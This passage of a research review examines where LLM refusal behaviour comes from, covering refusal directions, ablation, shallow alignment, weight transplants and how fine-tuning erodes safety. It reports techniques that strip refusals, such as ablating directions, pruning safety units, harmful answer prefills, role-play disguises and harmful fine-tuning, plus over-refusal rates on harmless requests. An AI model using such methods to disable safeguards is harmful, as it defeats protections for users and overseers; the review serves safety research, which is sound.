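Here p lists the probability the model gave each possible token, and e_t has a 1 for the correct first token, t, and zeros elsewhere. W contains a vector for each token, which the model uses to score that token. Training moves activations roughly opposite to g, toward the vector for the correct token. If nearly all refusals in the training data begin with "I", the request for a forged sick note and a request for bomb instructions get nearly the same push, though they have little else in common.

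Labunets uses the stable rank to measure how concentrated these pushes are. It is 1 if they all lie along one line and higher if they spread over several directions. For the first tokens alone, the stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I" and 16 if refusals are divided evenly among 16 first tokens.

In the finished model, the activations on 60 harmful requests, measured relative to the average for harmless requests, had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The changes that one step of refusal training would cause had a similar stable rank, but their main axis matched the refusal direction only moderately, with an average cosine of 0.56. Labunets calculated these changes in a model that had already finished training, so they may not match what happened while it was first learning to refuse.

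Labunets tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning versions of the instruction-tuned model to refuse ordinary chemistry questions, using refusals with between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. Labunets compared the versions at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. Versions trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction removed fewer of their refusals.

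So a single direction that can control refusal need not have come from pretraining. Training on repetitive answers can produce one, even for requests unrelated to harm. More varied refusals might make the behavior harder to remove, but the experiment tested only removing one direction, and Labunets doubts that variety alone would be a complete defense.

### Moral knowledge and refusal in Olmo 3

Reblitz-Richardson makes the most detailed case that safety training builds the link between harm and refusal. The study compares refusal with a "moral subspace", a set of three directions that separate moral from neutral text. One direction comes from short stories about people's actions, another from fables and the third from everyday moral judgments. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, the subspace in Olmo 3 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its fully pretrained form, rising to 0.999 by the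 end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages left it almost unchanged.

Refusal looked very different, with a cosine of only 0.155 between the base model's direction and the finished assistant's. This is above chance, since 95% of random directions with a similar statistical structure fell below 0.070, but the resemblance is weak. Estimates from different halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, so noise does not explain the low value. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base direction settled into its final form but came no closer to the assistant's.

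The paper exaggerates the difference by contrasting 0.155 with 0.999. The 0.155 compares the refusal directions of a base model and a post-trained one. The 0.999 compares the moral subspace at two points in pretraining, and the base model's refusal direction was also nearly stable between them. Between the base and post-trained models, the figure for the moral subspace is 0.757, which is still far above 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson also averaged the moral directions over the text itself but took the refusal directions from a formatting token just before the answer. A base model may not use that token as an assistant does, which could make its refusal direction look less similar to the post-trained model's than it is.

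To find out what the trained refusal mechanism responds to, Reblitz-Richardson used activation patching, which replaces part of one request's activations with the corresponding part of another's. The requests came in closely matched pairs, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Swapping all the relevant activations changed the model's internal signals for both refusal and moral judgment. Reblitz-Richardson then swapped only the part in the most important moral directions and measured how much of the full effect remained.

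| Moral directions included in the swap | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal leveled off after three. A single direction for harm reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal, about as much as all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson argues from this result that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on a narrow harm signal. If so, the model might judge the forged sick note dishonest and still not refuse the request, because the refusal mechanism doesn't use that judgment.

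The evidence for this is thin because it comes from one model and 42 pairs of requests. The original experiment used 23 of these pairs, and the 19 added later were inconclusive by themselves. In a related comparison, the moral subspace accounted for 21 percentage points more of the effect on judgment than of the effect on refusal, but the 95% interval (−7 to 39 points) includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question.

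The paper relies instead on the way refusal levels off. With 16 directions, the interval for refusal runs from 13% to 41%, well below the 66% for judgment. But this comparison leaves out the uncertainty in the 66%. The gap is also much smaller a few layers earlier in the same model, where the shares were 43% for refusal and 53% for judgment. And the patching test measures internal signals, so it doesn't show how many refusals would change.

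Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest exception. At that earlier layer, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgment, while harm alone reproduced 59% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to use broad moral information. That would also explain why removing its refusal direction made its moral judgments less accurate, while removing random directions of the same size did not. Qwen 2.5 7B fell between the two models, but 19 pairs were too few to place it. For GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson has only correlations, which suggest that refusal uses information about harm.

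Different kinds of ablation can also give different results in the same model, so a weak result may not mean that the direction is unimportant. Reblitz-Richardson's main ablation method cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%, whereas Du and colleagues cut it from 98% to 1%. The two studies used different requests, but Du and colleagues also removed the direction throughout the network, while Reblitz-Richardson changed a single layer. Llama may therefore be less resistant to ablation than the smaller drop suggests. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson's main method eliminated refusals on one test. Another method, which also changed one layer but acted on the activations directly, raised refusals from 62% to 78%. It made the model refuse 33 requests it had previously answered and answer 17 it had previously refused.

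### Separate signals for harm and refusal

If the chat model's direction mixes recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, pretraining could supply one and safety training the other. Zhao and colleagues found that trained chat models encode the two separately, at different points in the input. Chua and colleagues compared the harm and refusal directions layer by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were most alike in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the late ones. The team found the same separation in five model families.

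The choice of layer and token therefore affects what a "refusal direction" represents. Arditi and colleagues took their directions from tokens after the instruction, where refusal is clearest in a chat model, but often from middle layers, where refusal and harm overlap most. A base model's activations could align with such a direction solely because of its harm component.

Disguised requests also show that the harm or refusal signal can be suppressed without the other. Chua and colleagues found that asking the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed only the refusal signal, persuasive rewriting suppressed only the harm signal, and hiding requests in computer code suppressed both. When the team trained models to activate the two signals together, attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often. Their method also trained the models directly on written refusals, so the stronger link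 between the signals may account for only part of the improvement.

The separation is better established than the claim that the harm direction controls a model's judgments. When Reblitz-Richardson added a harm direction to Qwen 2.5 14B, a third of the model's judgments flipped, but an apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a more careful test that matched the size of the change and included random directions.

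### More than one direction for refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A user may ask for today's train times when the model has no internet access, or for a summary of a document that isn't attached. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, missing information and abilities the model lacks. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety-related directions were more similar to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

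Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. One direction might lead it to cite a policy and another to ask for more context. The team tested strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, where differences between directions would be hard to see, but the pattern also held as the strength increased.

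Ablation revealed differences that steering had not. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories. Removing a direction computed from all the categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations into smaller features and found that some are shared by many kinds of refusal and others are specific to one style or subject.

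This may explain LLaMA 1's behavior. Many of its refusals were claims that it was unable to help, so they may have depended on a direction that represents lacking an ability. Comparing harmful and harmless requests would largely fail to find that direction, so ablating the safety direction would leave those refusals in place. Kissane and colleagues raise much the same possibility. A base model may therefore contain several routes to refusal, and a test of one direction can miss the others.

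### Why the transfer tests disagree

Researchers have asked whether base models already contain the refusal direction in several ways, and each way tests something different.

| Test | Result | Part of safety behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Measure base activations along the chat direction | Harmful and harmless requests separate in four base models (Arditi and colleagues) | Harm recognition |
| Compute a direction from the base model and compare it with the trained one | Cosine of 0.155 in Olmo 3 (Reblitz-Richardson); very low in Llama 3.1 (Du and colleagues) | Harm recognition and perhaps the link, which this test can't separate |
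| Add the chat direction to the base model | Refusals increase in Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA 1 (Kissane and colleagues) | The later half of the link, from signal to refusal, and the wording |
| Ablate the chat direction in the base model | Refusals nearly disappear in Qwen and Gemma but not in LLaMA 1 (Kissane and colleagues) | The base model's own link |
| Ablate the base direction in the trained model | Refusals mostly survive in Llama 3.1 and Gemma but not in Qwen (Du and colleagues) | Whether the trained link uses the base model's direction |

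A base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests can separate clearly along a chat model's refusal direction even if the base model's own direction is quite different, which explains much of the apparent conflict. Suppose the base model's average activations for the two kinds of request are 10 units apart, along a direction that has a cosine of 0.155 with the chat model's. The averages are then 1.55 units apart along the chat model's direction. If individual requests vary by only about 0.3 units along that direction, it will separate nearly all of them.

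The same numbers may explain why transfer in the other direction tends to fail. Ablating one direction reduces a signal along another by a fraction equal to the square of their cosine, or about 2.4% for a cosine of 0.155. So if the base and trained directions have little in common, ablating the base direction should leave the trained model's refusals almost unchanged. The failed ablation in Llama 3.1 then largely follows from the low similarity and adds little independent evidence.

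In Gemma 2 9B, both results hold for the same pair of models. Ablating the chat direction stopped the base model from refusing, but ablating the base direction hardly affected the chat model. The most likely explanation is that the two calculations capture different things. The chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and almost no harmless ones, so the difference between its average activations on the two mostly reflects refusal. In the base model, the difference also includes topic, phrasing and style, and refusal may be only a small part of it. Safety training may also have given the chat model other mechanisms for refusal that the base model didn't have.

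Chatbot text in the pretraining data might explain why refusal directions transferred better to the Qwen and Gemma base models than to LLaMA 1. It can't fully explain the results of transfer from base to trained models, because Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 were also released after ChatGPT, and their base directions still gave little control over the trained models.

The experiments don't suggest that the link between a harm signal and refusal is purely elicited or purely instilled. Even LLaMA 1 refused when it received the right internal signal, so pretraining can supply the later half of the link, from the signal to refusal. This counts against the strongest form of the added-control view, under which a transferred direction should have little effect in a base model. But in Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, the trained model's refusal direction is largely different from any direction researchers have extracted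 from the base model. My best guess is that safety training usually builds a stronger and partly new connection between a harm signal and an ability to refuse, both of which the base model already had. In Qwen 1.5, it may have done little more than strengthen an existing connection.

These tests provide almost no evidence about where a model learned a developer's particular policies, because most of them compare plainly harmful requests with ordinary ones, and any developer's rules would refuse the former and allow the latter. To find out where a model learned that a forged sick note is acceptable as a prop for a school play, researchers would have to compute refusal directions from requests on which developers' rules disagree.

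## Comparing models before and after safety training

A refusal direction reduces the difference between two sets of activations to a single line, so it can miss much of what safety training changes. Researchers have therefore also compared base models with their safety-trained versions more directly, by looking at the words they predict and at their weights. They often find that the difference is small or limited to a few places. We need to know what that difference does before concluding that training merely brought out something the base model already had.

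### The first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer from another model whose safeguards no longer worked. They then gave both versions the request and a growing part of the answer, and at each position measured how much the two predictions of the next token differed. Their measure was the KL divergence:

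$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability the chat model gives to token x, and Q(x) is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. In the forged sick note example, with invented numbers, the chat model might give "I" a 90% chance of opening the answer and "Dear" 10%, while the base model gives the reverse. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the note is already half written, and the chat model splits 60–40 between two possible next words while the base model splits 50–50, the divergence is about 0.02.

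In both pairs of models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Lin and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared token rankings on the tuned model's own answers. Qi and colleagues' result is more worrying because they used harmful answers. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model predicts the rest of it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues started the chat models' answers with harmful text, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to more than half.

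They call this shallow safety alignment, and a little probability shows how it can pass ordinary tests. The chance of a harmful answer h to a request x is the chance of its first token times the chance of the rest given that token:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. In a test where the model generates its own first word, it will then give almost no harmful answers, even if the second factor hasn't changed.

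This concentration also appears on general chat requests. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B differed more than three times as much near the start of an answer as over the whole answer. Part of what Qi and colleagues measured may therefore be the general effect of turning a text predictor into an assistant.

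### Starting with a refusal

The first few words of an answer matter so much partly because a base model can continue a refusal quite well. Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their answers with stock refusals of various lengths. Without these openings, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma to 85.4%. When the answers began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

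Shorter openings worked less well. After "I cannot", Llama 2 still gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time, presumably because many sentences that begin this way aren't refusals.

Like Lin and colleagues' token rankings, this is good evidence that base models can continue a refusal, but not that they would start one. A base model would probably also refuse to write the honest email to the manager if its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot".

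Qi and colleagues argue that the usual training methods are unlikely to change much beyond these opening words. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, who rarely write half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model practices on its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening for training to penalize.

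### Training deeper refusals

To fix this, the team trained the model on the missing cases. They built 256 "safety recovery examples", each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the model learned to refuse immediately, and half the time it learned to refuse after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier answers, to keep its other behavior the same. They applied this training to the finished Llama 2 7B chat model because Meta hadn't published its training pipeline.

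| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer starts with 5 tokens of harmful text | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer starts with 40 tokens of harmful text | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimized text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, so the change reached deeper into the answer. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, that comparison doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests, which might have risen.

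In the training examples, an answer gives the first step of some dangerous instructions and then, with no transition, declines to help. Qi and colleagues note that this isn't coherent as natural language, so pretraining data can contain very little text like it. The phrases of the refusal were familiar from pretraining, but abandoning an answer halfway through is among the clearest candidates for instilled behavior in this literature. Training on 256 safety examples was enough to produce it.

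### What the output layer can learn alone

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is a matter of choosing different words. They froze the Llama 2 base model and trained only an adjustment to W, the final matrix that scores each possible next token:

$$\text{scores}=(W+\Delta W)\,f(x)$$

Here f(x) is the base model's final activations for the text so far. ΔW was trained to reproduce the predictions of the official chat model. The paper classes whatever the adjusted model could then do as superficial knowledge, because the layers that relate words to one another had not changed.

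| Llama 2 7B | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Grade-school math problems solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% in math. In one example, the adjusted model copied the chat model's orderly layout but got the sum of three numbers wrong. The output layer also removed nearly all of the divergence from the chat model in the first few tokens, but much less in later tokens.

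This supports the elicitation view for harm recognition. A matrix can only reweight what the final activations already contain, so if the adjusted model refuses harmful requests and still solves math problems, the base model's activations must already differ between the two. But the harmful requests came from AdvBench, where they are blunt, and a request for a bomb is easy to distinguish from a math problem. The comparison doesn't show whether the adjusted model could distinguish a forged sick note from a genuine one.

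The experiment suggests that alignment training instilled the link to refusal, because the adjustment that connects those activations to words such as "cannot" came from the chat model. The adjustment also isn't small in every sense. With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 activations, ΔW has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the model's weights. Chen and colleagues use "superficial" to describe where a change can be located, so a superficial link could still be entirely new.

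Training on a good assistant's style did not have the same effect. Fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 66% to 84%. Learning to answer helpfully in an assistant's format evidently didn't make the model safer, which counts against the idea that refusal is just another feature of that format.

### Neurons that matter for safety

Li and Kim tested their idea that refusal needs only a small part of the network by removing neurons and channels (single rows and columns of the weight matrices) from trained chat models. They scored each unit by how much its activation varied on safety data and on general tasks, and sorted the units into four classes. Safety-critical units matter mainly for safety, utility-critical units matter mainly for general ability, complex units matter for both, and redundant units can be removed with little loss.

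Safety-critical units made up 1.3% of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 1.4% of the chat version of Llama 3 8B. With these units removed and no safety instructions in the prompt, attack success rose from 18% to 84% in Llama 2 and from 29% to 93% in Llama 3. Average accuracy on general tasks fell by less than two points in Llama 2 and by 3.6 points in Llama 3.

Li and Kim write that safety relies on the small group of units, 1.3% of the model, but is not constructed by it. Most units were complex, which is another reason not to locate safety only in that group.

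They also tracked how units changed between Llama 2's base and chat versions. Many that had served only general ability in the base model became complex or safety-critical, while redundant units stayed mostly unused. This shows that safety training drew on working parts of the network. But the team sorted the base model's units into only two classes, useful and redundant, reasoning that it had not yet had safety training, so they could not have found safety units there even if some existed. The analysis therefore doesn't show what those working parts did with harmful requests before safety training.

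Another of their experiments suggests that training can give an important function to units that lacked one, without having to reuse working parts. They froze everything in the original Llama 7B except the 20% of units they had classed as redundant, then trained those units on instruction examples. The resulting model scored 3.5 on the first turn of a conversation test, compared with 2.83 when they trained all the weights. The experiment tested instruction following, not refusal.

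### Moving weights between models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They tested two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Each layer of these models contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the activations at each position separately.

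The larger test used 100 harmful requests that one model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights made the counterpart refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. For at least 31 requests, neither set of weights alone was enough to produce a refusal. Copying the MLP weights also made the counterpart refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests chosen in a similar way.

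The researchers added four-layer MLP blocks one at a time, always choosing the most useful one next, and chose layers 8 to 11 first in all six searches. That block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, while six of the seven blocks together produced 64. Adding the last block reduced this to 61. In the other pair of models, no single block produced more than 2 refusals out of 30, but all of them together produced up to 21.

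Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal is localized. I think their numbers support a weaker claim, that some layers matter more than others but refusal depends on layers working together. A transplanted block may fail because it receives activations from layers that never had the same training, so its usual inputs are missing. The larger test is also not a comparison with a base model, because its model without safety training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already learned to reason from another model's answers. The transplant therefore shows what one round of safety training added to a reasoning model, not how an assistant differs from a model that has only been pretrained.

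### A way around toxic features

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, give the most detailed account of how a tiny change in weights can alter behavior. They studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from before chat assistants. Each MLP in this model adds up many small contributions:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

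Here x is the input activation vector, kᵢ is a key that determines when unit i fires, and vᵢ is the vector the unit adds when it fires. The function σ is close to zero when x · kᵢ is negative. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxicity and looked for units whose vᵢ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Several of these vectors promoted insults and obscenities, and subtracting them from the model's activations made its text less toxic.

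They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and nontoxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. But the toxic units were still there. Every set of weights, including the keys and values of those units, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

Training had changed the activations that reached the toxic units. Many small adjustments in earlier layers added up to an offset that kept the activations away from those units' keys. Suppose a toxic unit has the key (1, −1) and a prompt produces activations of (2, 1). The product is 1, so the unit fires. If training shifts the activations by (−1, 0.5), they become (1, 1.5), the product is −0.5, and the unit barely activates. To confirm this explanation, the researchers strengthened the keys of a few toxic units, and the toxicity score rose back to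 0.458.

This case has elements of both elicitation and instillation. The nontoxic continuations in the training data were GPT-2's own most likely ones, so the model could already produce the behavior, but DPO added the offset that made it the default. Lee and colleagues suspect that the weight changes were small and spread out because DPO penalizes departures from the original model. If so, the small size of the changes partly reflects the training method and is weaker evidence about what the model had learned in pretraining.

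The study is limited as evidence about refusal because avoiding a swear word is much simpler than declining a request, and GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards.

### Features before and after training

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's activations as a sum of features, with only a few active at a time. If an autoencoder trained on a base model also reconstructs the chat version's activations well, the two models probably represent text in much the same way.

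Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its chat version too. *SAEs Usually Transfer*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that autoencoders trained on the base versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B did about as well on the chat versions as autoencoders trained on the chat versions themselves. They failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much between the two versions. Marks and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, among the reports of good transfer.

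Good transfer on average could still hide a difference in refusal, because refusal accounts for very little of a model's activity. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a more specific check in a Gemma chat model. Autoencoders from the base model reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, which rose to 0.98 after the autoencoders were trained further on chat data. The paper calls this slightly higher fidelity, but squaring the cosines shows that the base autoencoders missed about 26% of the direction's squared length, compared with 4% after the further training. Even the part they captured might be a new combination of features the base model already had.

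Minder and colleagues used a crosscoder to look for features that a chat model has and its base model lacks. A crosscoder learns one list of features for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. A feature appears to be new if its direction in the base model shrinks to zero. They found that an earlier version of this method produced many false positives, because it could set the base direction to zero even when the base model had the feature, or describe one shared feature as two separate ones.

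A corrected version still found features specific to the chat model, including several for refusal. One activated on requests for dangerous instructions, and another activated strongly on a prejudiced remark but not on a question about bombs. To test whether such features affect the chat model's predictions, the team added groups of them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the half of the candidate features most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the early part of the answer, compared with 6% for the least specific half.

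So training does seem to add features, including some for refusal. Minder and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs. This is a serious limitation for explaining where refusal comes from, because the added-control view predicts roughly the second case. They also studied only the middle layer of one small model in detail.

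### Different training, different mechanisms

If safety training only strengthened a mechanism the base model already had, different training methods should strengthen the same one. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each model in three ways: with ordinary SFT, with SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and with ORPO, a preference method that rewards the better of two answers. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, followed by the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

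| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5% / 6.0% | 72.1% / 0.4% | 33.3% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Gemma refused almost none of the harmless requests after SFT with reasoning, but nearly a third of them after ORPO.

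The internal mechanisms differed too. In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from SFT with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning.

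Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless requests to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, the largest effect after SFT came from one attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from an MLP in a late layer that promoted refusal, and after ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects after every training method.

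These results count against pure elicitation, in which training only strengthens a refusal mechanism that is already complete in the base model. The trained models all started from the same base weights, so the differences between them must come from training. The results are still compatible with a shared starting point for refusal from pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues found effects on refusal from the earliest layers onward in nearly every trained model, and interpreted this as a harm signal inherited from pretraining. I give that interpretation little weight because activations in the earliest layers mostly reflect which words are in the request.

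A defender of elicitation could answer that a base model has several routes to refusal and that each training method strengthens a different one. This is possible, since Joad and colleagues found many kinds of refusal. To test it, researchers would have to find each trained mechanism already at work in the base model, in some context where that model refuses.

The models also differed in more than their training method. The ORPO models trained on a different number of examples, and the reasoning models learned from explanations written by GPT-4o. A model trained to reason first is about to write reasoning when it finishes reading a request, which may make its activations look different even if it later refuses for the same cause. The researchers also kept the random seed fixed, so we don't know how much two runs of the same method would have differed. Chance is unlikely to explain why reasoning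 stands out, since the three model families agree, but the finer differences between components could be less stable. In Gemma, the ranking of components after SFT or ORPO changed considerably when the researchers resampled the test requests.

### When a small change is a new link

Those who think safety training elicits existing behavior usually point to how little it changes the model. It uses very few tokens compared with pretraining's trillions, barely moves the weights, and leaves most predictions the same, so they conclude that the behavior was already there after pretraining. This reasoning is sound for abilities that require a lot of information, such as chemistry, which nobody could teach a model by changing the first five words of its answers.

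Refusal requires a much smaller change to the weights. Suppose a base model already represents harm along one direction in its activations and can produce a refusal when they move along another. A single simple neuron could connect the two by reading the first direction and writing to the second. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, that neuron would have about 8,200 weights, roughly a millionth of a 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing overall weights would not reveal it, and most of the model's answers would stay the same. But the link would be new, and the model might never refuse without it.

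Conversely, training can be free to change every weight and still be close to pure elicitation, as in Askell and colleagues' context distillation.

A useful test would check whether the base model can use the signals that training appears to have added. Minder and colleagues ran a similar test, but they passed their altered activations to the chat model's later layers, which may have learned to turn such signals into refusals. Having the base model's own later layers finish the answer would show whether they could already do this. Researchers would also need to look for ordinary contexts in which the base model produces the same signals unaided. If it refuses when the signals are added but never produces them itself, then training built the link from prompts to those signals, even if it changed few weights.

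## How later fine-tuning undoes safety training

A small link between recognizing harm and refusing might be easy to break. A hospital or bank can fine-tune a model for its own work after the developer has finished safety training, and so can anyone who downloads an open model. Researchers have repeatedly found that this fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it. They disagree about why this happens and whether the model is returning to what it learned in pretraining.

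### What a little further training does

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that training on harmful examples could badly damage a model's safety behavior. Training on common, harmless datasets also weakened it, though less. The paper appeared soon after OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same result three years later, using seven chat models and several harmless datasets. Fine-tuning on general collections of instructions and answers weakened refusal in 54 of 63 runs. The median rise in compliance with harmful requests was 22 percentage points for two of the three collections and 15 for the third. Training on narrower tasks usually changed compliance by only a few points, but grade-school math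 raised it by 23 to 35 points in a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Runs that differed only in their random seed ended up as much as 26 points apart, so one company's safe result doesn't reliably predict another's.

A likely reason for the difference between datasets is that general instruction data consists almost entirely of requests that the assistant fulfils. These examples are harmless, but they teach the model to comply. Math problems teach this too, but in a much narrower setting.

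Newer models have the same problem. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B, a 2025 model, on four ordinary tasks in sequence. Attacks then succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.0% when they chose the training examples more carefully. Deliberately harmful data does far more damage. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and average attack success on requests for malicious code rose from 52% to 95%.

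These 2026 experiments used fairly small open models, mostly from 2023 to 2025. They don't show how much fine-tuning would reduce refusals in the newest frontier models, whose developers control who can fine-tune them and how.

### The elasticity theory

In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, presented at ACL 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues offer a general explanation they call elasticity, in which a model holds on to behavior in proportion to the amount of data behind it. Because alignment uses far less data than pretraining, they expect further training to disturb aligned behavior far more than pretrained behavior.

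The argument starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can use a language model to compress text by encoding each token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Training that improves the model's predictions therefore also shortens the compressed text.

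Ji and colleagues then treat everything the model trains on as one collection that it must compress with limited capacity. To simplify the mathematics, they write all text as zeros and ones and arrange the possible texts in a branching tree, of which a model of a given size can capture only the upper levels. The probability of each branch is an average over the datasets, weighted by size:

$$p^{\mathcal D}=\frac{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|\,p^{\mathcal D_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal D_i|}$$

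Here |𝒟ᵢ| is the size of dataset i. Pretraining supplies nearly all the text, so it dominates the average.

Next, someone adds a small amount of new data. Let 𝒟₁ be the pretraining data, 𝒟₂ the alignment data and 𝒟₃ the new data. The main theorem compares how quickly the model's compression of the first two changes:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad k=\frac{|\mathcal D_1|}{|\mathcal D_2|},\quad l=\frac{|\mathcal D_3|}{|\mathcal D_2|}$$

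The γ's are compression rates, adjusted to make the datasets comparable, and Θ means the two sides have the same order of magnitude. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much text as alignment, the model's fit to the alignment data should change roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force F acts on both, and the stiffer one stretches less:

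$$F\propto |\mathcal D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{\mathcal D_i})$$

The size of a dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring, and the change in KL divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset corresponds to how far the spring stretches.

The theory predicts resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior, so aligning it should be harder than undoing the alignment. Rebound means that the more strongly a model is aligned, the faster it should revert when it is trained in the opposite direction.

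The derivation assumes that the texts in each dataset follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation. It also assumes that the model learns all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and neural networks often forget old material just because they are learning something new. The theorem does not account for training order, so some of the forgetting it attributes to dataset size may be this ordinary forgetting.

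### Testing resistance and rebound

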